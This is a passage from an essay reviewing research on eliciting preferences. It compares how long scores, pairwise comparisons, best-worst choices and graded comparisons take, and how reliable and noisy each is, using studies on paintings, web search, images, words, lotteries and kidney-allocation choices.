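|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 105 |
| 50 | 50 | 237 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 100 | 573 | 4,950 |

Suppose a comparison takes half as long as a score. Comparing every pair is then quicker than scoring if there are four projects or fewer, and sorting is quicker if there are six or fewer. With 100 projects, sorting takes almost three times as long as scoring, and comparing every pair takes 25 times as long.

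Sorting is also fragile, because one careless answer can put a project in the wrong half of the list, and the resident never gets a later question that would correct the mistake. When ten residents' projects are compared in every possible pair, each project appears in nine comparisons, so one mistake matters less.

Two recent studies of paintings reached opposite conclusions about which method takes less time because they used very different numbers of pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 annotators scored paintings and then compared them in pairs. A single score and a single comparison took similar amounts of time, with annotators' medians between 12 and 46 seconds for a score and between 21 and 28 seconds for a comparison. But in total, the scores took about 7 hours and the comparisons took about 108 hours.

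In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took 10.7 seconds and a score took 27.3 seconds. The study estimates that five scores for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, while five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours and ten would take 30. Ten comparisons per painting would cover only 2% of the possible pairs, and comparing every pair once at the same speed would take almost 1,500 hours.

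### Search results

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) timed six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages. The pages were the top five results from each of three search engines for 51 real queries, so each query had up to 15 different pages. The employees scored pages on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect", compared them in pairs, or made graded comparisons in which they could call one page "definitely" better. Each employee saw any given query in only one format.

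The median time was 2.87 seconds for a comparison, 3.15 for a graded comparison and 6.33 for a score. All six people took longest over scores. Both kinds of comparison were quicker partly because the winning page stayed on the screen for the next comparison, so there was at most one new page to read after the first pair. When a page appeared for the first time, the medians were 3.89 seconds for comparisons, 5.40 for graded comparisons and 6.33 for scores. Plain comparisons were still clearly quicker than scores, but the advantage of graded comparisons over scores fell from 3.18 seconds to 0.93.

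Two people comparing the same pages agreed on the better one about 76% of the time. When Carterette and colleagues converted scores into comparisons and broke ties at random, agreement was about 66%. Breaking ties at random puts scores at a disadvantage, as it did in the crowd experiments. If people had agreed on 70% of the tied pairs, overall agreement would still have been higher for direct comparisons, but if they had agreed on more than 80%, it would have been higher for scores. Such high agreement seems unlikely, because pages with the same score are probably harder to tell apart than the average pair.

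The word "definitely" meant different things to different people. When one person called a page definitely better, the other person did so only about one time in five.

If someone preferred page A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so sorting the pages instead of comparing every pair should lose little information here. People could also reject a page as "bad", which removed it from all later comparisons. With sorting and rejection, 15 pages needed about 40 comparisons instead of 105.

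Even so, the comparisons probably took longer overall. At the median speeds, 15 scores take about 95 seconds, 40 comparisons about 115, and all 105 comparisons about 300. These totals are rough, since medians don't add up exactly. Carterette and colleagues needed only about 15 comparisons, or 43 seconds, to find out which of two search engines was better. They asked the most informative questions first and stopped once the remaining answers could no longer change the winner. This method doesn't fully rank the pages.

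### Reading time and ties

Comparisons are quicker to decide but can take longer to read. Hui and Berberich (2017) measured reading time and deciding time separately in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*. Crowd workers judged 12 web documents for each of 12 queries, either by giving each document one of three grades or by comparing all 66 pairs. They saw the possible answers only after clicking a button to show they had finished reading. At least three workers judged each document or pair.

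| Format | Seconds to decide | Seconds including reading |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.60 | 24.24 |
| Comparison | 1.79 | 34.17 |
| Comparison with ties allowed | 2.07 | 32.43 |

Workers decided about 30% faster when comparing than when scoring, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With reading time included, a comparison took 41% longer than a score. Workers earned the same amount per document read, so the comparisons cost $62.10 in total and the scores $9.36.

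How much the extra reading matters depends on whether people remember what they have read. From the average times, one can estimate how long a single worker would need for 12 documents:

| Method | Rereading both documents every time | Reading each document only once |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | – | 4.8 minutes |
| Sorting, 33 comparisons | 19 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| Every pair, 66 comparisons | 38 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

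Scores are still slightly quicker in the right-hand column, which assumes perfect memory. The Microsoft employees were closer to this case, because they kept seeing the same pages. Reading can also cancel the advantage of comparisons when the texts are short. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between comparing captions and scoring them. Scoring a caption took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. A town that describes each project in a paragraph should expect smaller time savings than one that shows residents two pictures.

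Hui and Berberich also found that allowing ties made the answers less consistent. Workers called two documents equivalent in 39% of their answers. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for plain comparisons, 0.25 with ties allowed and 0.17 for scores. The main problem was that workers disagreed about what counts as a tie. Their agreement on only whether a pair was equivalent or different was 0.07.

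They pooled the workers' answers for each pair and checked every set of three documents for contradictions. Without ties, 96% of the sets were consistent. With ties allowed, only 75% were, and among sets with two or more ties, only 32% were. Even careful answers can produce these contradictions, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. A resident may find the playground about as good as the mural, and the mural about as good as bicycle racks, yet clearly prefer the playground to the racks. A sorting procedure that treats "equivalent" as "equal" will then put projects in the wrong place.

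It is less clear whether ties made the answers less accurate. Hui and Berberich checked the answers against scores from trained judges at TREC, a long-running programme for testing search systems. The judges' scores implied a tie for 216 of the 792 pairs, and workers without a tie option could not match them on those pairs. Hui and Berberich counted half of these pairs as agreements, which gave 74% agreement for plain comparisons, 61% for comparisons with ties and 53% for scores. If all 216 count as disagreements, plain comparisons drop to 59%, still above scores but no longer above comparisons with ties.

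### Image quality

Pictures take little time to look at, and comparisons did much better with them. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, tested ten photographs, each in six altered versions. Three versions had different amounts of compression and three had different amounts of sharpening. Observers used one of four methods:

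- **Single score:** see one image for three seconds, then put it in one of five categories from "bad" to "excellent"
- **Double score:** see the original and an altered version, one after the other for three seconds each, then score both
- **Comparison:** see two versions side by side and pick the better one
- **Graded comparison:** see two versions side by side and move a marker to show which is better and by how much

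Seventeen people took part in the scoring experiments and eleven in the comparison experiments. Everyone repeated their experiment three times on different days. A sorting procedure chose the pairs for both kinds of comparison.

Mantiuk and colleagues estimated how many rounds fit into a 30-minute session, using conservative figures that 80% of observers should be able to meet. A round covers all the versions of one photograph, so these figures already allow for the extra answers that comparisons need.

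| Versions of each photograph | Comparison | Graded comparison | Single score | Double score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 130 | 65 | 40 |
| 6 | 63 | 40 | 32 | 17 |
| 11 | 31 | 18 | 20 | 10 |

With two versions, observers could complete more than twice as many rounds with comparisons as with single scores. With 11 versions, this advantage was smaller, and observers could now complete fewer rounds with graded comparisons than with single scores.

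The fixed viewing time explains part of the result. With 11 versions, a round took about 90 seconds for single scores and 58 for comparisons. The 90 seconds included three seconds of viewing for each of the 11 versions and the original, or 36 seconds in all. Without that viewing time, a round of single scores would have taken about 54 seconds. People must look at an image before scoring it, so the true time for single scores lies somewhere between 54 and 90 seconds.

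To measure how well each method could tell versions apart, Mantiuk and colleagues used the effect size:

d = |difference between the average results for two versions| / standard deviation

A larger effect size (d) means that the difference between versions is larger relative to the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation allows methods with different scales to be compared. Comparisons had a significantly larger effect size than either kind of score. Graded comparisons fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other method.

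The effect size also determines how many rounds a researcher needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the harder of two differences in compression, the requirement on a typical photograph was 29 rounds of comparisons, 48 of graded comparisons or 66 of single scores. Combining this with the speeds for six versions gives the time needed for the same accuracy:

| Method | Harder difference | Easier difference |
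|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Graded comparison | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Single score | 62 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Double score | 64 minutes | 48 minutes |

Here comparisons were still much quicker when the whole job was counted, because each one was quick and fewer rounds were needed. Mantiuk and colleagues caution that single scores may do better when the differences between images are larger.

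The graded comparisons were disappointing, given that each one contains a plain comparison plus an amount. Mantiuk and colleagues suspect that people answer simple questions more consistently. Their analysis may also have wasted information, because it used only the stated gaps between neighbours in the final ranking. With eleven observers, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage or disadvantage. It shows that grading took extra time, but leaves open whether a better analysis could have found value in the extra answers.

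### Best-worst choices

Best-worst choices reduce the number of questions because each choice gives several comparisons. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (2019), Burton, Burton and colleagues note that comparing every pair of 50 faces would take 1,225 comparisons, while a design like theirs would need only 50 best-worst choices. The choices don't cover every pair, but each face appears several times with different rivals. A simple score for an option is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

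Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst choices with scores on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers either scored how positive each term was, from −4 to 4, or picked the most positive and most negative term from sets of four. Each format received about 64,000 answers. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split each format's answers into random halves, the average correlation between the two halves' rankings was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for scores.

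The difference was bigger for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for scores. Workers also gave a term a different score 37% of the time when they saw it again minutes or days later.

Best-worst choices reached a reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term, while scores needed ten. But each best-worst answer involves four terms, so workers looked at each term 12 times, compared with ten times for scores. The two formats were therefore about equally reliable per look. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the formats on the number of answers and did not measure how long the answers took.

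Burton and colleagues found a similar advantage, and a similar imbalance, when people judged faces. Participants either scored each of about 30 faces once or made about 30 best-worst choices from sets of five or six, then repeated the task several days later. For distinctiveness, the average correlation between a person's two sessions was 0.66 with best-worst choices and 0.53 with scores. For trustworthiness, judged on a different set of faces, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63.

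In the best-worst version, people saw each face five or six times. What if they had scored each face twice? A standard formula predicts the reliability of the average of two answers from the reliability r of one:

reliability of two = 2r / (1 + r)

For scores this gives 0.69 and 0.77, slightly higher than the figures for best-worst choices. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but people may remember their first score and repeat it, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If the estimate is roughly right, best-worst choices are worth using for faces only when each choice takes less than about twice as long as a score.

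More answers can also change which format is better. Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, collected best-worst choices for 1,040 words and tested whether these or scores from earlier studies better predicted how long people take to recognise a word. When people judged how pleasant a word is, best-worst choices predicted better with one, two or four answers per word, there was no clear difference with eight, and scores predicted better with 16. When they judged how exciting or concrete a word is, best-worst choices predicted better at every number of answers.

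If the formats differed only in noise, their predictions should become equally good with enough answers. For several qualities, the predictions showed no sign of converging, so Hollis and Westbury suspected that the formats measure partly different things. A format that predicts recognition times better is also not necessarily more accurate. When people judged at what age they had learned a word, best-worst choices predicted recognition times better than typed ages did, but both agreed equally well with independent evidence about when children learn words.

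Best-worst choices show only how an option compares with the others in the set, so a resident who likes every project and one who hates them all can give identical answers. More answers won't fix this. If the town later adds projects, it also needs to collect new choices that compare them with the old ones.

### Equal counts or equal time?

Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, estimated that labelling a set of items with best-worst choices takes about 4.5 times as long as putting them into categories. Four trained linguists looked for bias in 107 sentences from messages in which employees praised a colleague. Assigning categories took 25 seconds per sentence, or about 45 minutes in total. Each best-worst choice among four sentences took 60 seconds, and the whole job took about three and a half hours.

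The ratio of 4.5 is for the whole job, which involved about two best-worst choices per sentence. For a single answer, the ratio is 60 to 25, or 2.4. In the quicker version, the linguists chose from six types of bias rather than giving scores, and choosing a type may take more or less time than giving a number.

Glenn and colleagues found that the simple labels contained much of the same information. The share of linguists who saw any bias in a sentence correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst result. They also warn that best-worst choices waste effort when most items lack the quality being measured. In a larger collection of such messages, 88% of sentences showed no bias, so many sets of four would have contained nothing to choose between.

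A plain slider may be enough for large jobs. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers how positive product reviews were. Their benchmark was repeated rounds of best-worst choices, which sorted the reviews into ever finer groups. They then tried several ways of scoring 100 of the reviews directly, with ten answers per review. The slider was the quickest of these and among the most reliable. Its average scores and those from a seven-step scale both had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings.

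Han and colleagues conclude that a slider gives similar results to repeated best-worst choices with much less effort. Their experiment supports using the slider as a substitute, but it can't show which format is more accurate for the same time spent. They timed the direct formats only against each other, and took the figure of 4.5 from Glenn and colleagues. The star ratings are also scores, so using them as the standard of truth may favour other scores.

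The time per answer can reverse the result of a test with equal counts. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, three best-worst choices per term were as reliable as ten scores. Best-worst choices therefore save time if each takes less than 3.3 times as long as a score. Suppose a score takes 10 seconds:

| Time for one best-worst choice | Three best-worst choices | Ten scores | Quicker format |
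|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds (2.4 times as long) | 72 seconds | 100 seconds | Best-worst choices |
| 45 seconds (4.5 times as long) | 135 seconds | 100 seconds | Scores |

Anyone who mistakes 4.5 for the ratio per answer would therefore pick the wrong format in this example. But the example combines reliability figures for short phrases with times for whole sentences, so it can't show which format is better for sentences.

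The case for comparisons is stronger with single words. Hollis and Westbury's crowd workers completed a page of 20 best-worst choices in about a minute, or three seconds per choice. At that rate three choices would take nine seconds, so ten scores would be quicker only if people could read and score each word in less than 0.9 seconds.

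## Does asking "how much better?" improve on a plain choice?

Grading a comparison takes extra time, and in the experiment with altered photographs it showed no sign of helping people tell the versions apart. Grading helps if people say "much better" more often when the gap between two options is bigger. Psychologists usually assume this is true, and some statisticians have worked out what happens if it is false.

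### Personality questionnaires

People who take a personality test can agree with every flattering statement in it. A test can prevent this by making them choose between two equally flattering statements, but each choice gives little information, and test-takers complain when both statements fit them. In *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018) tried to remedy these problems by asking test-takers how strongly they preferred one statement to the other.

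In Barcelona, 595 psychology students compared 60 pairs of statements about themselves, choosing from five answers that ran from "much more" for one statement, through "equal", to "much more" for the other. They then scored the same 60 statements one at a time on a five-step scale. Both formats measured the same five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness.

The analysis starts from Thurstone's model, in which the gap a student feels between two statements is the true gap in utility (how well each statement fits the student) plus random error. It then adds thresholds that turn the felt gap into an answer. A small felt gap leads to "equal", a larger one to "a little more", and one beyond the last threshold to "much more". The student is therefore more likely to answer "much more" when the true gap is bigger.

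Reliability was above 0.8 in both formats and about 0.05 higher for scores. To find out what the grades had added, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares merged the five answers into two and repeated the analysis. Reliability fell by between 0.07 and 0.10. A test would need about two-thirds more questions to make up for a fall from 0.84 to 0.76, or roughly 100 pairs instead of 60, according to the standard formula relating reliability to test length.

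That probably overstates the benefit of grading. The merging put every "equal" answer on the same side, whereas students forced to choose would often have picked the statement that fitted them slightly better.

Students' wish to look good may also explain part of the small lead for scores. A student who wants to look good will score all the flattering statements too high, and that consistency can be mistaken for reliability. When all the traits were coded so that higher values were more desirable, their average correlation was 0.195 for scores and 0.137 for graded comparisons. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suspect that the students presented themselves favourably when giving scores, even though nothing was at stake.

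*Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (Zhang, Luo and Li, 2023) compared choices with two, four and five possible answers against scores with the same numbers of answers. With two answers, scores were more reliable than choices. With four or five, both formats had similarly good reliability. People found the choices harder to fake but more demanding. The choices were also less prone to response styles, such as a habit of picking extreme answers whatever the question.

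Zhang and colleagues recommend graded choices over both plain choices and scores. In an article from the University of Illinois, Zhang also advises including a middle answer for statements that fit equally well. The experiment with web documents suggested the opposite, since allowing ties made the workers less consistent. This may be because those workers had to agree with one another about the same documents, while test-takers describe only themselves.

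Simulations also support using more grades. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, simulated graded questionnaires under 960 conditions and found that more answer categories generally increased reliability. More categories also reduced a problem that best-worst choices share, in which the answers show which of a person's traits is strongest but not how that person compares with others.

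Reliability also depended on the choice of pairs. It was good when half the pairs set a positively worded statement against a negatively worded one, and lower when only a fifth did. When both statements were positive or both were negative, the researchers needed to choose the combinations carefully. But these simulations don't show whether real people's grades carry information, because the simulated answers come from a Thurstone-type model in which grades depend on the gap.

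### How many grades?

Researchers disagree on the best number of grades. De Beuckelaer and colleagues, who studied the question by having 122 students divide points between brands, note that some researchers favour seven scale points, a few favour more, and others find five just as good. An odd total of n points can be split in n + 1 ways, so five points allow six answers and eleven allow twelve. People in Miller's experiments could tell apart about six levels, so a longer scale may add little.

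Grades also bring back some of the miscalibration that plain choices remove, because one resident may say "much better" where another with the same preference says "slightly better". These habits can differ between countries. *An empirical assessment of the cross-national measurement validity of graded paired comparisons* (De Beuckelaer, Kampen and Van Trijp, 2013) analysed comparisons of margarine brands by 4,560 people in fourteen nations and found evidence of bias between nations.

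### Does stated strength follow the real difference?

Lotteries are a good test because an experimenter can make one better by a known amount. In *Beyond choice*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013) had 138 people make 100 choices between pairs of lotteries. People answered by dragging a marker from the middle of a bar towards the lottery they preferred. As the marker moved outwards, the text below it changed from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and "very much better". At the end, each person played one of their chosen lotteries for real money, and the strength they had stated did not affect their pay.

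In 20 of the pairs, one lottery was better beyond dispute. For example, a 15% chance of £16 or £25 is better than a 15% chance of £15. The improvement was either small (£1 or one percentage point) or large (£10 or ten percentage points). Among people who preferred the better lottery, 58% rated it only "slightly better" when the improvement was small, compared with 21% when it was large. These percentages combine the published counts for the pairs that people saw twice, with each person's two answers averaged.

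Asking people how strongly they prefer an option can also reveal differences that their choices don't show. One pair of lotteries offered an even chance of £25 or £12 against a 60% chance of £25. Another offered a 50% chance of £12 against a 10% chance of £25. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the difference in utility between the two lotteries is the same in both pairs. About nine in ten people preferred the safer lottery in each pair, so their choices give little reason to doubt the theory. But 44 of 68 people rated the safer lottery at least "much better" in the first pair, and only 7 of 69 did in the second.

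Butler and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the method:

- **Few distinct answers:** many people stopped the marker just after the wording changed, so they were using a handful of categories on what looked like a continuous scale.
- **Confidence:** some people seem to have reported how sure they were. Of the 1,359 answers at the very end of the bar, 883 concerned pairs in which one lottery was better beyond dispute, even though it was sometimes better by only £1.
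- **Uneven noise:** in one group, a person's two answers to the same question differed by 1.04 categories on average for large improvements and 0.70 for small ones.

They had also tried asking for strength in money, but the amounts disagreed systematically with people's choices.

Graded answers remain noisy even when people put a lot of effort into them. In *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons* (Huber and Holbrook, 1982), 32 listeners compared jazz recordings for about four hours each, stating their preference on a scale from 0 to 5. Differences in how much people liked the recordings explained about 45% of the variation in the answers. Listeners also tended to favour whichever recording they heard second, but this bias explained only 2–4% of the variation.

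### How many times as valuable?

A survey can also ask for a ratio instead of offering words. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021) presents a web tool that asks how many times as valuable one item is as another, using a sorting procedure to pick the pairs. Sempere prefers varying the pairs to the simpler method of rating everything against one fixed item, because varying them reveals contradictions. In one trial, a user valued item B at 50 times item A and item C at 100 times item B, which implies that C is worth 5,000 times as much as A. When asked to compare C with A directly, the user gave a ratio of about 1,000.

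Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried the tool on six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly, but their ratios differed widely. For one researcher, the most valuable work was worth about 10⁵ times as much as the least valuable, and for another, more than 10¹² times as much. One person's answers implied that one work was worth 400 times as much as another, but the same person put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly.

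Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, fitted a simple model to these answers, with v for an item's value:

log(stated ratio) = log v(A) − log v(B) + error

For five of the six researchers, the error had a standard deviation of 0.86 to 1.04 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. The sixth looked much less consistent, with a factor of about nine, but four outlying answers caused most of this. Errors of this size can easily produce contradictions like 400 against 33. The 400 is the product of three answers, so it contains three errors, and the direct answer of 33 contains a fourth. A mismatch at least that large would happen about 15% of the time.

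Despite this noise, the ratios contain information about the size of differences that plain choices would miss. On average, a researcher's top work was worth about 40 million times the bottom one. Someone who compared those two works a hundred times would pick the same one every time, so their choices couldn't show whether it was ten times or ten million times as valuable.

Preference strength is a difference in value, so ratios are harder to use for it. Projects worth 100 and 10 differ by 90, while projects worth 10 and 1 differ by only 9, although both ratios are ten. Errors also grow with the value of the item. After pooling all six researchers' estimates, Moss put Shannon's paper at between 44 and 10,740 times the value of a reference paper. That range leaves little doubt that Shannon's paper ranks higher, but a total that included it would be almost meaningless. Ratios also make no sense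 if an option is worthless or harmful, so Sempere's tool assumes that every work has positive value.

### When adding up strengths makes a ranking worse

If grades follow the gap, adding them up should give a better ranking than counting plain choices. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that the reverse can happen. Their model has no ties. An answer k is positive if the person prefers A and negative if they prefer B, and its size is the stated strength, from 1 up to K. The probability of each answer is proportional to

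exp( φ(±γ) + ψ(k) )

where γ is the true gap u(A) − u(B), with a plus sign for answers that favour A and a minus sign for those that favour B. The function φ turns the gap into a tendency to choose one side, and choosing φ(γ) = γ/2 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The function ψ sets how common each strength is, and it is the same for A and B.

To decide which option ranks higher, one can add up all the answers with their strengths, or count each answer as just +1 or −1. Which total is more trustworthy depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of an answer divided by its variance. Write t for tanh(φ(γ)), which in this model is simply the share of people's answers that favour the better option minus the share that favour the worse one. Write S for the signal-to-noise ratio of the strengths by themselves, ignoring direction. Then:

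- Plain answers: t² / (1 − t²)
- Graded answers: t² / (1 − t² + 1/S)

The graded version has an extra term, 1/S, in the denominator. Its ratio is therefore always lower unless everyone always states the same strength.

Suppose there are two strengths, "slightly" (1) and "much" (2), and people use them equally often. The average strength is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so S is 1.5²/0.25 = 9. Let t be 0.3, which means that 65% of answers favour the better project. Then:

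- Plain answers: 0.09/0.91 = 0.099
- Graded answers: 0.09/(0.91 + 0.111) = 0.088

The number of answers needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to this ratio, so it takes about 12% more graded answers than plain ones to reach the same accuracy. For a 95% chance of ranking the two projects correctly, the town would need about 27 plain answers or 31 graded ones.

This is because, in the model's formula, the gap affects which side a person picks, but once they have picked, only ψ determines the strength. It is as if the resident chose the roof and then tossed a coin to decide whether to say "slightly" or "much". Adding up such answers gives some votes double weight at random, which adds noise but no information about the projects.

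More grades make the loss bigger. This table shows how much more data graded answers need when t is 0.3. The last column gives the worst possible case in which stronger answers are never more common than weaker ones:

| Strengths on each side | All equally common | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 22% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 150% |

Xu and colleagues prove that plain counting beats adding up strengths once there are enough answers, both for two items and for longer lists. In some of their two-item simulations, adding up strengths did better in small samples. This seems to be because they counted ties as failures, and plain counts tie much more often. With 50 answers and the smallest gap they tried, plain counting puts the better item ahead about 58% of the time, and adding up strengths does so about 62% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the figures become 64% and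 63%.

The theorem is about how to analyse answers already collected. Its plain answers are graded answers with the strengths removed, so it doesn't show how asking for grades compares with asking for plain choices from the start. A town that had collected grades could still ignore them, losing only the time people spent giving them.

### Which model describes people?

In the model that Agresti applied to graded comparisons, called the adjacent-categories model, strength does carry information. Put the answers in order, from "mural much better" to "playground much better". The gap changes the odds between each answer and the next by the same factor:

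P(next answer up) / P(this answer) = constant × e^gap

The constant may differ from step to step. If all four answers are equally likely when the projects are equally good, every constant is 1. For 65% of answers to favour the playground, each answer must then be 1.36 times as likely as the one below it. Here are the resulting percentages, alongside those for the other two models under the same assumptions:

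| Answer | Xu and colleagues | Agresti | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground much better | 32.5% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Playground slightly better | 32.5% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| Mural slightly better | 17.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Mural much better | 17.5% | 14.8% | 14.5% |

A plain count can't distinguish these models, because the playground gets 65% in all of them. But in Agresti's model, 58% of those who prefer the playground say "much better", compared with 42% of those who prefer the mural, so adding up strengths now helps. Plain answers would need about 22% more data than graded ones in Agresti's model, and about 29% more in the threshold model.

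One can test which model fits by checking whether "much better" becomes more common as the gap between the options grows. Xu and colleagues' model implies that the mix of strength ratings stays the same among people who choose the better option. The lottery experiment contradicts this, since the share of "slightly better" answers fell from 58% to 21% when the improvement was larger.

A second check is whether people state weaker preferences when they pick the wrong option. In the lottery pairs whose layout made the better option harder to spot, the results were mixed:

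| Improvement | "Slightly" among correct answers | "Slightly" among mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 152 of 237 | 22 of 34 |
| Large | 62 of 250 | 16 of 21 |

With large improvements, mistakes were much weaker than correct answers, as Agresti's model predicts. With small improvements there was no difference, but the models' predictions hardly differ there either. Averaging each person's two answers also makes mistakes look weaker than they were, because someone who gave contradictory answers ends up near the middle.

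Xu and colleagues used film ratings for their test with real data. They treated the difference between a person's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, then used 70% of these comparisons to predict which film the remaining people preferred. Counting how many people preferred each film predicted better than adding up the rating differences. However, nobody in these data had directly stated how strong their preference was, and the test favours counting. Suppose 60% of viewers rate one film a star higher and 40% rate the other three stars higher. Counting picks the first film and is right for 60% of the remaining viewers, while adding up picks the second and is right for 40%, even if the ratings contain no noise.

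For projects with no right answer, the town could ask the same residents for plain choices on several occasions, estimate each person's gaps from those choices, and check whether that person says "much better" more often when the gap is large. Checking each person separately matters because pooling the answers can change the result. If some residents always say "much" and others always say "slightly", whatever the projects, their pooled answers will fit Xu and colleagues' model and the town should ignore the strengths. If each resident's strengths follow the gaps but on a personal scale, the town could divide them by that resident's average strength before using them, provided it has enough answers from each person to estimate the average well.

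## How noisy are answers when there is no right answer?

Researchers can check a guess about someone's age against a birth certificate, but they have no equivalent record for a preference. Neither the experimenter nor the person answering can observe the true value behind a rating or a choice (Polanía, Woodford and Ruff, 2019, *Efficient coding of subjective value*). Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, avoid this problem by studying choices between lines, whose lengths can be measured.

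Researchers who want to study preferences themselves have three main ways to estimate noise, and each also picks up things that aren't noise:

| Method | What it treats as noise | What else it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Changed answers | Real changes of mind, and arbitrary picks between equally good options |
| Predict later choices from earlier scores | Choices that go against the scores | Noise in the choices, and changes of mind in between |
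| Fit a model with an error term | Answers the model doesn't predict | Consistent preferences that don't fit the model |

Asking the same question twice can't separate noise from a change of mind, but asking it many times sometimes can. A resident who answers roof, roof, roof, playground, playground, playground has probably changed their mind, while one who keeps going back and forth probably hasn't. People who repeat a remembered answer, on the other hand, look less noisy than they are.

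### The same choice up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's short profile gave details such as time on the waiting list and the years of life they would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of the two studies, the 52 participants included in the analysis saw each of these pairs twice per session.

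Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person picked whichever patient they picked more often. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for three easy pairs, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for three controversial pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability for the controversial pairs was 90% to 95%.

Stability can't fall below 50%, so these percentages need careful reading. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear about 59% stable on average, since one side usually comes up more often. Someone who changed their mind for good halfway through would appear only 50% stable, despite answering consistently before and after the change.

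Careless clicking can't explain much of the instability, because it would have affected the easy pairs too. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either, since people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice on a controversial pair (11 to 14 seconds) than when they stuck to it (9 or 10 seconds). Choices were also more stable when people's other answers implied a larger gap in priority between the two patients (the rank correlation was 0.54). The random-utility model predicts this, but indifference would also produce it. As Boerstler and colleagues note, someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without any change in their values.

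The study also gives an idea of how much of the disagreement between people is noise. In one controversial pair, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, so two answers from different people would disagree about half the time. We can estimate from the average stability and its spread that two answers from the same person would disagree only about 20% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from people having different values.

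Fitting a model can also exaggerate noise. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, agreement was still only 89%. So about half of the disagreement between models of the same real person came from learning that person's rule from only 60 answers.

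People change their scores too. Users rate the same item differently at different times, which limits how well any recommendation system can predict ratings. Designers of these systems call this limit the "magic barrier". In the word experiment described earlier, people changed 37% of their scores when they saw a term again. This is more than the 20% for choices between two patients, but it doesn't show that scores are noisier. The scale had nine steps, which gives people many more ways to change an answer than a choice between two patients does, and a change from 3 to 4 hardly matters.

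### Choosing lotteries and pricing them

A fairer comparison needs a common unit. Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, measured the noise of choices and prices in pounds. They had 24 people attend five sessions on different days and answer questions about 28 pairs of lotteries with prizes of up to £40. Participants chose between the lotteries in each pair on three occasions. They also put a value on each of the 56 lotteries in three ways:

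- **Willingness to pay:** bid for the lottery in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid
- **Willingness to accept:** name a selling price in an auction where the lowest seller receives the second-lowest price
- **Incentivised pricing:** name the sum that would be just as good as the lottery, then receive either a randomly drawn sum, if it is at least that high, or the lottery (economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method)

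At the end, each person played out one randomly selected question for real money and earned £34 on average, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

The analysis assumes that each person has one attitude to risk, which determines what every lottery is worth to them. It then adds a random error to each answer:

- Price: stated price = value + error, after a correction for bias
- Choice: pick A if value(A) − value(B) + error is above zero

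The spread of the error is the noise. Hey and colleagues estimated it separately for each person and method, leaving out two people whose answers fitted the model perfectly. They also calculated each person's chance of putting two lotteries in the right order, either by choosing or by pricing both. The medians below come from their individual results:

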